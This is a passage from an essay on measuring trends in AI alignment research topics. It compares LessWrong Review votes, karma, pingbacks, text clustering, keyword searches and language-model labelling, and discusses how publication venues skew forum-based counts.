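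LessWrong published the results for 2024's posts on 7 February 2026, between 13 and 25 months after the posts appeared. If the team keeps the same schedule, posts from 2025, including the first ones on emergent misalignment, will not have results until early 2027.

| Year of posts | Posts published | Posts nominated | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,703 | 75 | 59 |
| 2021 | 4,506 | 452 | 238 |
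| 2022 | 5,330 | 579 | 333 |
| 2023 | 6,264 | 662 | 408 |
| 2024 | 4,826 | 671 | 363 |

The figures come from *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* and *Voting results for the 2024 review*. They show participation growing until the 2023 Review and then slipping, but "nominated" does not always mean the same thing. The table has 579 nominations for 2022, while *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023) gives 339 at the end of the nomination phase. The larger number seems to include any post with a vote, and the smaller one only posts with enough votes to continue. Using one source for one year and the other for the next could therefore show a fall of about 40%, or a rise of about 70%, that never happened.

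A few hundred voters is a small group for judging individual topics. In the 2022 Review, 168 posts received 5,007 votes, about 30 per post. In the 2024 Review, only 135 of the 363 voters voted on six or more posts. If a dozen enthusiasts for a technical subject vote one year but not the next, posts on that subject could move a long way in the rankings.

Established users have most of the voting power in LessWrong's Review. In the 2022 Review, the 121 voters with at least 1,000 karma were 36% of all voters and cast 56% of the votes. Their votes counted triple under the rules of the time, which would have given them almost 80% of the total weight if their votes were otherwise the same size as everyone else's. Since the 2023 Review, LessWrong has multiplied each person's votes by the strength of their strong vote. Most longtime users now have a multiplier of about 8 or 9, and a few reach 14.

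Vote weighting can change which topic ranks first. In one earlier Review, voters as a whole preferred the Microcovid project, a tool for estimating the risk of catching Covid-19, but voters with at least 1,000 karma preferred a draft report on AI timelines, as did Alignment Forum members, by a wide margin. If groups disagreed in a similar way after the 2023 change in weights, the result could look like a change in users' interests.

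The rules also exclude recent arrivals. Only people who had created their accounts before 1 January 2023 could vote in the 2023 Review, so by the final vote every voter had been registered for around two years or more. A topic followed mostly by newcomers will do worse in the Review than in ordinary karma.

Despite these limits, the Review shows which posts people still value after the excitement has passed, which the other measures do not. *Simulators* was third when nominations closed in December 2023, but it finished 15th after several weeks of written reviews and a final vote. Some voters may have changed their minds about it, or people who skipped the nominations but voted in the final round may have had different tastes.

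The Review can also identify a subject that is gaining interest. *AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion* won among 2023's posts, and the AI Control tag has since grown to 771 posts. But a single winner, or even a top ten, is weak evidence. Judging by their titles, eight of the ten highest-placed posts from 2022 were about AI, compared with four of the ten from 2023. Interest in AI had surely not halved, and the difference could be due to a couple of close contests, the new vote weights, or a good year for essays on other subjects. One author can also have a large effect, as when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith took first place and five other places in the top 50 for 2024.

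### The same posts on all four measures

Six posts from September 2022 allow a direct comparison of karma, comments and pingbacks. The karma and comment counts are from the list that LessWrong showed in June 2026, and the pingback counts are from the earlier spreadsheet. Three of the posts are not among the 99 with the most pingbacks, so each had 11 or fewer.

| Post | Karma | Comments | Pingbacks | Place in Review |
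|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Simulators* | 719 | 170 | 128 | 15th |
| *The Redaction Machine* | 548 | 48 | 11 or fewer | 32nd |
| *Losing the root for the tree* | 516 | 31 | 11 or fewer | 25th |
| *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* | 448 | 45 | 22 | 9th |
| *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* | 344 | 141 | 11 or fewer | 53rd |
| *The shard theory of human values* | 266 | 67 | 43 | 49th |

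*Simulators* leads on karma, comments and pingbacks, but *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring*, an essay on why experiments often don't measure what their designers intended, did better in the Review. *The Redaction Machine*, a short story, has twice the karma of the shard theory post but at most a quarter of its pingbacks. This makes sense, as people can love a story without having a reason to link to it in their own work.

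*Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* has the second-highest number of comments but ranks lowest in the Review. Forecasts like this are easy to argue about and can quickly become outdated. Comments and pingbacks would give very different estimates of interest in AI timelines.

The "sharp left turn" post, with 97 pingbacks and 43rd place, is more like the shard theory post. Both introduced ideas that other alignment researchers later developed or disputed, and both received more links than their karma would suggest.

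The choice of measure also affects how much of LessWrong's attention seems to go to AI. One commenter listed the 29 posts from 2022 with the highest inflation-adjusted karma and counted 18 about AI. Judging mainly by titles, roughly 18 of the top 29 posts in the Review are also about AI. But of the 29 posts with the most pingbacks, 27 are about AI, and the other two are from the self-linking series that includes *Notes on Resolve*.

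AI's share of the site's top posts that year was about 62% by karma or Review vote and 93% by pingbacks. Readers evidently valued many posts on other subjects, but those posts seldom became part of a longer exchange. AI posts did, because hundreds of people were working on related problems and answering one another in public. Pingbacks are therefore a better guide to where a research community is active than to what readers enjoy, and they tend to understate interest in subjects whose best posts are self-contained.

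## Finding topics in the text instead of the tags

A topic's average karma, comments or pingbacks can only be as accurate as the list of posts assigned to it. LessWrong's specific tags miss many posts, and the fraction they miss changes over time. Analysts can avoid this problem by using the text of posts to assign them to topics. They can have a program group similar posts, count the posts that contain certain keywords, or ask a language model to label each post.

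### The five clusters of 2022

The main text-based study of alignment topics is *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), by Kirchner, Smith and colleagues. The researchers collected about 54 million words from forums, papers, blogs, books and interviews, but concentrated on 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv. They used about 28,000 LessWrong posts only for comparison, so the results leave out alignment posts that never appeared on the Alignment Forum.

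The researchers first used SPECTER, a program trained on scientific papers and the citations between them, to turn each article's title and abstract into a vector, which is an ordered list of 768 numbers. Many forum posts have no abstract, so the researchers used the first two to five paragraphs instead. The individual numbers have no obvious meaning, but articles on similar subjects get similar lists, so a computer can measure how far apart two articles are, like two points on a map.

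Next, a method called k-means sorted the vectors into groups, or clusters. It starts with a few centres, assigns each article to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its articles, and repeats until nothing changes. Suppose four articles have the values 1, 2, 8 and 9 on a single scale, and the centres start at 1 and 2. The articles at 2, 8 and 9 are closest to the centre at 2, which moves to their average, 6.3. The article at 2 is now closer to the centre at 1, so it switches to that cluster. The centres then move to 1.5 and 8.5 and stay there.

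Researchers using k-means have to choose the number of clusters. Adding clusters always brings articles closer to their cluster centres, so researchers usually look for the point where another cluster brings them only slightly closer. Kirchner and colleagues chose five and acknowledged that the choice was partly subjective.

The clusters had no names at first, so the researchers looked at who had written the most articles in each one, chose a name, and checked it against the most frequent words. Author names were not used to make the vectors, so it was encouraging that different people dominated different clusters. Authors are still an imperfect guide, as Stuart Armstrong is among the top five in four of the five clusters.

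| Cluster | Subject | Articles | Share | Mostly on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Formal and conceptual groundwork | 988 | 31% | Alignment Forum |
| Value alignment | Learning what people want, and keeping AI from acting against it | 670 | 21% | Alignment Forum |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | 19% | arXiv |
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment | 567 | 18% | arXiv |
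| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI | 383 | 12% | Alignment Forum |

The cluster names are fairly loose. In the paper's appendix, the word clouds for agent alignment, alignment foundations and tool alignment are titled "reinforcement learning", "agent foundations" and "language modeling". Someone looking for a trend in language model research might ignore the third cluster if they saw only the name "tool alignment".

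The cluster sizes also don't add up, because the five clusters contain 3,201 articles but the two sources have only 2,845 between them. The paper does not explain the other 356. Adding the 372 reports and articles that the researchers had collected from outside arXiv would give 3,217, which is 16 too many. The researchers also downloaded the forum again in June 2022, 11 weeks after the download they analysed, but this is unlikely to explain the gap because the forum probably didn't gain 356 posts in that time. If all the extra articles were in alignment foundations, its share would be 22% instead of 31%, so small differences between the clusters may not mean much.

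### Growth and the split between platforms

Kirchner and colleagues found that the number of articles published per year grew from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 by 2022. Some of this growth reflects a new place to publish, since the Alignment Forum opened in 2018. The field started with alignment foundations, whose share fell as the other kinds of work developed.

It is hard to tell how fast the shares changed. The caption for the chart of cluster sizes describes yearly numbers, but the scale runs to 2,500 articles, nearly the size of the whole collection, so the chart probably shows running totals. The chart of shares may too. Running totals would make any change look slower than it was. For example, if 300 of a field's first 400 articles are about foundations but only 100 of the next 400 are, the share in new work drops from 75% to 25%, while the share of the running total drops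 only to 50%.

The study's clearest finding about the two platforms is that theoretical work tended to appear on the Alignment Forum and applied work on arXiv. The researchers counted foundations, value alignment and governance as theoretical, and agent and tool alignment as applied.

Part of this split could come from the method. SPECTER was trained on scientific papers, and the researchers gave it abstracts from arXiv but opening paragraphs from the forum. A forum post might open with an anecdote or a note about the programme that funded it, even if the rest describes an experiment. The two sources tended to occupy different areas of the researchers' map, although they blended into each other. If k-means partly separated essays from abstracts, the essay clusters would come mostly from the forum whatever their subject.

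The finding is still plausible, since the forum grew out of a site for theoretical research. An analyst could check it by having a language model write an abstract for every forum post and repeating the clustering. If many posts moved into the applied clusters, the original split partly reflected writing style.

### A false decline on arXiv

Kirchner and colleagues' first plot of their articles by year showed the number of arXiv papers dropping dramatically after 2019, while Alignment Forum posts kept increasing. Researchers seemed, from this chart, to be moving their work from arXiv to the Alignment Forum.

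The researchers suspected that their own data collection had caused the decrease. They had started with a bibliography of alignment papers from 2020 and added newer ones by hand, using two other bibliographies, a newsletter and their own searches. A list built this way is usually least complete for the most recent years. In their summary for LessWrong readers, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, they called the cause "spurious" and wrote that they had fixed it.

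Missing papers also affect the cluster shares, because most work on agent and tool alignment was on arXiv. Suppose people publish 100 forum posts on foundations and 100 papers on agents in one year. If the collectors find only 40 of the papers, agent alignment's share appears to be 29% instead of 50%. An applied topic could seem to shrink relative to theory just because its papers were harder to find.

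To find the missing papers, Kirchner and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. It used logistic regression, which gives each of the 768 numbers a weight and combines them into a score from 0 to 100%. The researchers started with the 707 alignment papers and another 1,679 papers that these had cited. They set aside a fifth of the papers for testing and trained the classifier on the rest.

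On the test papers, the classifier had an **AUC** (area under the curve) of 0.75, which means that a randomly chosen alignment paper has a 75% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen cited paper. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect classifier would get 1. The classifier also gave low scores to 1,000 quantum physics papers, although these are easy to tell apart from AI research.

The researchers then scored every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence section and kept those that scored above 75%, a cutoff unrelated to the AUC. This added 4,621 papers, and with them included, the number of arXiv papers rose as quickly as the number of forum posts.

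### Does the repair work?

The explanation for the drop is convincing because the numbers fell around the time the original bibliography ended. It is much less certain that the number of alignment papers grew as quickly as it does in the repaired chart.

The classifier added six and a half times as many papers as the researchers had found by hand, and it drew them from the whole history of the arXiv section. It therefore filled a gap after 2019 and also replaced a hand-picked list with a much broader definition of alignment research.

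Some of the added papers must be mistakes, and mistakes alone can create the appearance of growth. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts 5% of ordinary AI papers. If the AI section grows from 5,000 papers a year to 15,000, the number of mistakes rises from 250 to 750. The chart would show rapid growth even if the number of alignment papers stayed the same. However, the test used papers that alignment researchers cite, which are harder to classify because they are often close to alignment. The classifier probably makes fewer mistakes on typical AI papers than its AUC of 0.75 suggests.

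Another problem is that the researchers chose the cutoff partly by looking at how Alignment Forum posts scored, and then compared the accepted papers with those same posts. The number of accepted papers also depends on the cutoff, so the results can't show which platform published more alignment research. The trend over the years depends less on the cutoff, since a different one would probably raise or lower every year's count together. Repeating the analysis with cutoffs of 60% and 90% would test this.

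The best check would be to read a random sample of the papers the classifier accepted from each year. Suppose it accepted 500 papers from 2018 and 1,500 from 2021, and readers judged 60% of the 2018 sample and 30% of the 2021 sample to be about alignment. The corrected numbers would be 300 and 450, an increase of 50% instead of 200%. Without such a check, the arXiv data give no good evidence of a decline, and they don't show that papers kept pace with forum posts.

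### Problems with using clusters for trends

Five clusters are too few for most questions about alignment topics. Neither interpretability nor corrigibility has its own cluster, so posts on those subjects are counted in larger ones. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of AI risk posts before and after ChatGPT, used the program BERTopic to find 108 topics in about 900 LessWrong posts and their comments. Brooks sorted the EA Forum's posts from 2024 and 2025 into separate sets of 2, 5, 12, 30 and 60 clusters, and found the clusters not very interesting on their own.

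The number of clusters can change the apparent trend. If interpretability is one cluster out of 12, its growth is easy to see, but with 60 clusters it might split into several small ones, some growing and some shrinking. An analyst who reports only one set of clusters should at least check whether the trend also appears in another.

A topic's keywords or title can also be misleading. In *From Paperclips to Bombs*, one topic had the keywords "language", "llm", "llms" and "actor". The researchers expected it to be about language models acting as agents, but when they read the posts, they found that "actor" mostly referred to people, as in "bad actors" who might use a model to cause harm. *FutureLens* (2026), a study of computational linguistics papers, also warns that a cluster with a plausible title may contain little more than routine descriptions of experiments.

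Even a well-named cluster groups texts by wording, which is a poor guide to their methods. A mathematical proof about reward hacking and an experiment on it may use many of the same words. Two interpretability papers that use the same technique may share little vocabulary if one is about language models and the other about game-playing agents. Kirchner and colleagues point out that articles in a cluster need not share a method or research agenda.

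New topics are especially difficult to classify. Emergent misalignment did not exist as a topic in 2022, so k-means would have to put a 2025 post about it into one of the five existing clusters. Rerunning k-means on all the posts would create new clusters, but it could also move older posts between clusters, changing the figures for past years. *Comment-level Topic Drift Analysis in the Reddit Corpus* (2026) instead clusters comments separately within each period and then matches similar clusters across periods. This allows new topics to appear, but someone still has to decide how similar two clusters must be to count as the same topic.

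Kirchner and colleagues tested whether their clusters were stable, but the test was weak. After adding the 4,621 papers, they redrew the two-dimensional map and saw that the original clusters still held together. They did not report rerunning k-means, which might have drawn different boundaries. The new papers were also unlikely to disrupt the clusters, because the classifier had picked them for being similar to papers already in the collection.

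Changes in writing style can affect clusters too. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found that AI safety papers were becoming more similar to AI ethics papers, but noted that AI writing tools might recently have contributed by making scientific prose more uniform. Forum posts could also become more alike as more authors use language models to draft or edit them.

### Keyword trends

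Searching for keywords is the simplest way to find a topic in text. An analyst chooses some words, counts the posts that contain them each month, and divides by the total number of posts that month. Anyone can repeat the count and get the same answer, and the result doesn't depend on how actively people tagged posts that year.

Search terms are difficult to choose. "Corrigibility" works well because it has few other uses. "Control" appears in posts about almost anything, so it can't single out those on AI control, while "AI control" misses posts that describe the idea in other words. Vocabulary also changes, so a search for "interpretability" will miss some older posts that used "transparency" for the same subject. This makes the subject appear to have grown faster than it did.

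The comparison of "nematode" with "existential risk" on the EA Forum has a similar weakness. People often shorten existential risk to "x-risk", or name a particular danger such as a pandemic, while anyone writing about nematodes almost has to use that word. The chart therefore understates interest in existential risk more than it does interest in nematodes.

Brooks also had a language model summarise each month of 2025 in one sentence. The July summary was about careers, a saturated job market and short AI timelines, but did not mention soil animals. A keyword can be common in a month even if most people weren't discussing it.

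Adding more keywords may still miss relevant posts. *From Paperclips to Bombs* used lists of words to sort posts into two categories, but 60% of the posts fitted neither. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) compared keywords with a language model that read the full text of scientific papers. The keyword matches were reliable, but the model also found papers that used AI but contained none of the usual terms.

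### Labels from models

A model can label posts in several ways. The one that takes the least computation is to compare each post's vector with those of example sentences. *From Paperclips to Bombs* used 32 examples of abstract risk, including one about nanobots turning everything on Earth into paperclips, and 32 of tangible risk, including one about jailbreaking ChatGPT. Each post went into the category whose examples it resembled more.

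To check the classifier's labels, three people independently classified 40 posts and then agreed on the right answers. The classifier matched those answers 85% of the time, while pairs of people had agreed with each other 80.1% of the time. The two figures can't be used to rank the classifier against people, because a person would probably also agree more often with a consensus they had helped to reach than with another person. With only 40 posts, the 85% has a margin of error of about 11 points.

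The study found that the share of posts about tangible risk rose from 28.5% in the year before ChatGPT to 39.5% in the year after. The researchers thought these simple counts probably overstated the change because they ignored uncertainty about individual posts. But if the classifier's error rates were the same in both years, the counts would understate it. For example, if the classifier mislabelled 15% of the posts about tangible risk and 15% of the others, true shares of about 19% and 35% would appear as 28.5% and 39.5%, so a real increase of 16 points would look like one of 11. Errors would exaggerate the increase only if the error rates changed between the two years in a way that raised the second figure relative to the first.

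Leaving out posts whose classification is uncertain changes the results. The researchers' preferred confidence cutoff kept 55% of the posts. With a higher cutoff, the shift after GPT-4 was no longer statistically significant, perhaps only because too few posts remained. The share of authors who wrote about both kinds of risk fell from 94% to 2.3% as the cutoff rose. Part of this drop is automatic, since an author with only one remaining post can't appear in both categories.

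The study's monthly chart appears to show the shift beginning before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The researchers attributed this to monthly averaging, which could explain a rise between the November and December points, because the line joining them starts to climb before the release, but not a rise that began months earlier.

Using a full language model is more flexible than using example sentences, because an analyst can give the model a written definition of the topic. An older model, FLAN-T5, misclassified most posts in the same study's early tests. The researchers expected newer models to do much better but lacked the hardware to run them.

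*Whose Safety?* (2026) shows how this can work on a large scale. A first pass screened the abstracts of 69,290 papers, more than the number of posts on LessWrong, and kept doubtful cases to avoid missing relevant papers. A second pass examined the 3,172 possible safety papers more carefully and confirmed 2,182 of them, or 68.8%. Stopping after the first pass would have made the total about 45% too high. Of the confirmed papers, 779 were about interpretability and only one was about AI welfare, so even a large collection may be too small to show trends in some topics.

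Giving the model a fixed list of topics helps. *Paper Espresso* (2026) let a model invent its own labels and got 6,673 of them for roughly 13,400 papers, with 19 to 408 new labels each month. Some of these presumably described new subjects, but others may have been new names for old ones. Until someone merges the overlapping labels, counts of them have the same problem as counts of LessWrong's overlapping tags, on a far larger scale.

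Labelling only a sample of posts saves money but makes monthly estimates less precise. In the EA Forum project, Alejandro Botas had a model grade every fourth post since 2024 on qualities such as its reasoning and use of evidence. An analyst who labelled topics the same way on a forum with 400 posts a month would have a monthly sample of 100. For a topic that appears in 5% of posts, the estimated share would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so most monthly changes in the estimate would be noise.

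Botas checked the grades only against karma, and recommended comparing them with human experts' judgements as a better test. Topic labels are easier for people to check, since two people can usually agree more readily on whether a post is about interpretability than on whether it is well reasoned. A second model is a weaker check than a person. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* used Gemma 3 to review 500 of Gemma 2's decisions, but two models from the same family may well make the same mistakes.

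Language models can also invent things. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is a guide to the field whose compilers went through every Alignment Forum post and every arXiv paper on alignment from that year. A reader pointed out in the comments that three of the works listed for their own group had correct links but made-up titles, and that a supposed critique didn't seem to exist. Invented titles would ruin a count based on titles that a model had gathered, but they matter less when a model only labels posts that someone has already downloaded.

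### Recent work on LessWrong

Nobody seems to have used these methods to chart topics across all of LessWrong in 2025 or 2026, although much of the technical work is done. *Semantic search over every LessWrong post* describes turning every post on the site into a vector. *I built a semantic search engine for LessWrong* describes a similar tool that covers 36,220 posts, excluding those with less than 5 karma. Both tools find posts that resemble a given text. Someone could add dates to either collection and cluster the posts to produce a much larger version of Kirchner and colleagues' analysis, though the second collection would be less complete because of its karma filter.

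The table compares the main ways of finding a topic's posts.

| Method | Cost | Recall | Stability over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | Very low | High for core tags, often low for specific ones | Poor, because tagging habits change |
| Keywords | Low, apart from choosing the words | Good for topics with distinctive names | The search stays the same, but authors' vocabulary changes |
| Clusters | Low for computing, higher for reading and naming | Every post gets a cluster, but small topics disappear into large ones | Old clusters miss new topics, and new clusters change past figures |
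| Model labels | Highest, especially for long posts | Usually the best, if the definition is clear | Good if one version of a model labels every year |

The methods can also be combined. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used 216 hand-picked keywords to find candidate papers on AI safety and ethics, then had a language model remove the irrelevant ones. This costs little, but it misses papers that contain none of the keywords. LessWrong has few enough posts that a cheap model could screen all of them, as in the first pass of *Whose Safety?*, and pass the promising ones to a better model.

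Whichever method they use, analysts should check some accepted and some rejected posts by hand, because poor recall shows up only in the rejected ones. A small random sample won't be enough for a rare topic. If a model rejects 40,000 posts and 400 of them are on the topic, a random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing none of the 400. It is better to check rejected posts that have a related tag, contain a likely keyword, or narrowly missed the cutoff. Checking early and late years separately helps show whether recall has changed.

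## Which alignment work appears on the forums and which does not

Better topic labels help an analyst find only work that somebody has posted. Much alignment research never appears on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, and many ideas posted there never become papers.

Kirchner and colleagues counted alignment writing from many sources in 2022. Leaving out newsletter summaries of other people's articles, their collection contained:

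| Source | Items |
|---|---|
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 |
| Posts on blogs and personal websites | 1,326 |
| arXiv papers picked by hand | 707 |
| Wiki entries | 582 |
| Transcripts of talks and interviews | 494 |
| Reports and articles outside arXiv | 372 |
| Books | 23 |

The Alignment Forum supplied 38% of these 5,642 items, more than any other source. That figure is rough, because a book and a two-page note each count as one item, some blog posts also appeared on the forum, and the researchers chose which blogs to include. One of those blogs, Qualia Computing, is mostly about consciousness and contributed 278 posts. Still, an analyst who looked only at papers or only at the forum would have missed most of this writing.

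### What paper counts miss

The best reason to use forum data is that some kinds of research, such as conceptual arguments, have few other outlets. Paul Christiano's 2019 Alignment Forum post *What failure looks like* describes how people might gradually lose control to AI systems that pursue easily measured goals. A count of papers leaves it out, although Kirchner and colleagues cite it in their paper alongside academic articles.

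In *An alignment journal coming soon*, MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) announced a peer-reviewed journal intended partly to fill this gap. They wanted work that deserves a more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets, but that machine-learning conferences would probably reject, for instance because it doesn't improve a standard benchmark score. Even this journal may not take the most speculative work. When a commenter asked about very abstract philosophy, the reply was that "even a slight perception of softness" could hurt a new journal in a technical field.

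Research agendas, which set out what people plan to study and why, are also hard to publish as papers. arXiv's moderators may decline research proposals. They have also become stricter about position papers in computer science, which argue for a view instead of reporting results. According to The Decoder, arXiv never officially accepted position papers, but moderators used to allow some. The new journal's scope statement, *The Alignment Journal: organization, personnel, and scope* (2026), lists agenda essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution among the submissions the journal rejects without review. Agendas are useful evidence of interest because they show what people intend to work on before there are results to count.

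The forums also carry negative results. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on the Alignment Forum that sparse autoencoders had done worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and that it had decided to give them lower priority. An analyst who read the post would have learned that a leading group was losing interest in the topic, and why. A chart of papers would show the change only after the papers already in progress had come out, and it would not show the reason.

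The Alignment Journal's editors want more negative results, including refutations and failed attempts to make an idea mathematically precise. But a commenter on the original announcement learned that they had no plans yet to publish replications of experiments. For now, a forum post may be the easiest way for someone who repeats an experiment and gets a different result to report it.

### How far the forums run ahead of papers

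The forums can also record an idea before it appears in a paper, though by how much varies a lot.

| Idea | First post under that name | Paper | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesa-optimization | 31 May 2019 | June 2019 | Less than a month |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 14 December 2021 | December 2022 | 12 months |
| Emergent misalignment | 25 February 2025 | 24 February 2025 | None; the paper came first |

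**Mesa-optimization** occurs when training produces a system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, which may differ from the goal its developers intended. Evan Hubinger and four co-authors introduced the term in a series of Alignment Forum posts and released the same material as a paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, within days, so the lag between the posts and the paper is close to zero. The lag is several years if measured from Yudkowsky's earlier discussion of much the same problem, under the name "optimization daemons", on the explanatory site Arbital.

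**Eliciting latent knowledge** took longer to move from the forum to papers. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Christiano, announced the problem in a forum post that linked to a long online document. A year later, Collin Burns and colleagues released *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, a paper on a closely related problem. An analyst searching paper titles for the exact phrase would have waited longer still. One paper with the phrase in its title, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, appeared in December 2023, 24 months after the post.

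Jan Betley and colleagues released their paper on **emergent misalignment** about a day before they announced it on LessWrong. Forum users then posted follow-up experiments and theories for months. The topic would start at about the same time in a chart of forum posts as in a chart of papers, so forum posts were not an early sign of it.

Three ideas are far too few to give a typical lag, and all three became well known. Many forum ideas never lead to a paper, and an average based only on successful ones leaves these out. A burst of posts about a new idea is therefore good evidence that people are discussing it now, but much weaker evidence that papers will follow in a year.

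### Work that never reaches the forums

The largest visible gap on the forums is work by academics who publish through conferences and preprints. In Kirchner and colleagues' agent alignment cluster, which came mostly from arXiv, the four most prolific authors were Sergey Levine, Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, all professors at the University of California, Berkeley. Levine had 55 articles in the cluster. A chart based on forum data would leave out most of this work, which fits the split between theory on the forum and applied research on arXiv.

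Publication counts understate the gap because group sizes differ. Alignment Forum posts typically have one to four authors, while some of the arXiv papers have more than 60. Part of the difference is technical, since some forum users could not add co-authors until 2019. If 60 people spend a year on one paper and one researcher writes 12 posts in the same year, the researcher's topic appears 12 times as active in a count that combines papers and posts.

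Many company researchers don't post either. In *Announcing: OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog* (Bashkansky, 2025), Naomi Bashkansky described joining OpenAI's alignment team in January and finding more safety research than expected. Much of it had no suitable place to be published, because it was too short or informal for the company's main blog and "most OpenAI researchers aren't on LessWrong". Forum data from before the new blog therefore understate OpenAI's safety research, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

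Private documents and conversations are even harder to count. Kirchner and colleagues mention semi-public drafts and instant messaging among the ways alignment researchers communicate. Some of this becomes public. Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines appeared on LessWrong, and MIRI published a series of its researchers' online discussions in late 2021. But the participants choose what to release and when. If researchers stop posting about a sensitive topic and discuss it in a private channel, the forum record looks the same as if they had lost interest.

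Policy research often comes out as a report on an institution's website. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, for example, issued Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* in 2018. Kirchner and colleagues found 323 articles on all subjects available only as PDFs, and had to extract the text from each. The Alignment Journal won't do much to fill this gap, as it is currently unlikely to review governance papers. A forum count of governance work therefore depends heavily on whether someone posts a summary of each report or links to it.

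### Full posts and links

A link of this kind counts as a post, however short it is. The *AI alignment fieldbuilding* tag page, for example, includes these two entries:

| Entry | Reading time | Karma | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Safety Unconference NeurIPS 2022* | 1 minute | 25 | 0 |
| *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* | 15 minutes | 26 | 1 |

The first is a link to an event's website, and the second is a detailed report on a training programme. They have almost the same karma and add equally to the tag's count. If the report had been a one-minute read linking to a page elsewhere, the count would be the same, but a keyword search or clustering program would have far less text to analyse.

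One paper can also become several posts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* was the basis for seven, the last of which appears on the LessWrong page of Jermyn, an Anthropic researcher. They add as much to a post count as seven posts that each link to a different paper.

LessWrong marks link posts and shows the reading time of every post, so an analyst can count short links, full posts and parts of a series separately. Excluding the links altogether would discard evidence of interest, because someone thought the linked work was worth other readers' attention, even if the forum doesn't contain it.

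### When work moves to another venue

A venue shift is a move of work on a topic from one place of publication to another, with no change in the amount of work. Its effect on a forum chart depends on how much of the work published elsewhere also gets a forum post:

**forum posts = work first published on the forum + cross-posting rate × work first published elsewhere**

Suppose researchers produce 100 pieces on a topic in each of two years. In the first year they publish 60 on the forum and 40 elsewhere, and in the second year 30 on the forum and 70 elsewhere.

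| Cross-posting rate | Forum posts, year 1 | Forum posts, year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 30 | −50% |
| 50% | 80 | 65 | −19% |
| 90% | 96 | 93 | −3% |

At a rate of 90%, the move barely changes the number of forum posts. But if the rate also falls from 90% to 50% between the two years, the number drops by about a third, from 96 to 65, even though the researchers did as much work as before.

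Alignment blogs run by AI companies are the most likely cause of such a shift today. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* publishes research notes and early findings that its authors don't think warrant a full publication, which is very close to what many researchers use the forums for. Its index lists 78 entries up to July 2026:

| Period | Entries |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 5 |
| 2023 | 6 |
| 2024 | 11 |
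| 2025 | 37 |
| January to July 2026 | 19 |

Output more than tripled in 2025 but has not kept growing since, as the first seven months of 2025 had 21 entries. Part of the jump may come from the team beginning to publish shorter pieces, since a few entries are recruitment notices or team announcements and many of the older ones are full papers.

These numbers are tiny compared with the thousands of posts LessWrong gets each year, but they could matter for a specialised topic. Since March 2025, seven of the blog's entries have had some form of the word "audit" in their titles, most of them about testing whether a model has hidden goals or other hidden behaviour. At least one of the seven is also on LessWrong, since Jermyn's page there includes the paper on auditing models for hidden objectives. If the other six were not, and LessWrong had, say, 20 posts on the subject over the same period,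 it would be missing nearly a quarter of the combined total.

OpenAI's blog opened in December 2025. Its introductory post, *Hello World*, compares the blog to a lab notebook for ideas that are too early, narrow or fast-moving for a full paper. OpenAI also expected to share work there that it would not otherwise have published. Any such posts make internal research public without taking work from the forums, so it would be wrong to count them as a shift in venue.

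OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* also carries more general essays. Its front page has listed *An Alien Mind*, in which Jakub Pachocki reflects on how hard it is to keep increasingly capable AI aligned and calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Essays like this have long been common on LessWrong. If company researchers come to prefer to publish them on their employers' sites, the forums could lose some of the conceptual writing that makes their data valuable.

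A member of the Google DeepMind team said that they usually post informal work straight to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The researcher was replying to a comment on Bashkansky's announcement, which suggested that DeepMind might copy OpenAI and Anthropic because its existing blog mostly shared finished papers. The researcher thought a separate website mainly helps the company's reputation and does little for readers. For MONA, a method for discouraging models from cheating their way to a reward over several steps, the team wrote one post for LessWrong and another for its own blog, aimed at machine-learning researchers with less interest in safety.

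Forum counts therefore include more of DeepMind's informal research than of OpenAI's or Anthropic's. If work on a topic shifted from DeepMind to Anthropic, the number of forum posts about it could fall even though their combined work on it stayed the same.

The Alignment Journal could affect comparisons between forum posts and papers by raising the number of papers without any new research. Every submission must normally be available on arXiv or another standard preprint server, so someone who would once have stopped at a forum post may now turn it into a preprint as well. The journal was accepting manuscripts by invitation in 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its sister project ILIAD, which has held conferences and produced proceedings, gives theoretical researchers a similar reason to write papers.

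Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each author to two new papers a month, which also affects that comparison. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Monthly submissions across all subjects had nearly doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. They rose again in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). There is no evidence so far that the limit has moved alignment work to the forums or anywhere else. But papers from before and after the change were submitted under different rules, so an analyst should mark the date on any chart that compares posts with papers.

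### Does cross-posting solve the problem?

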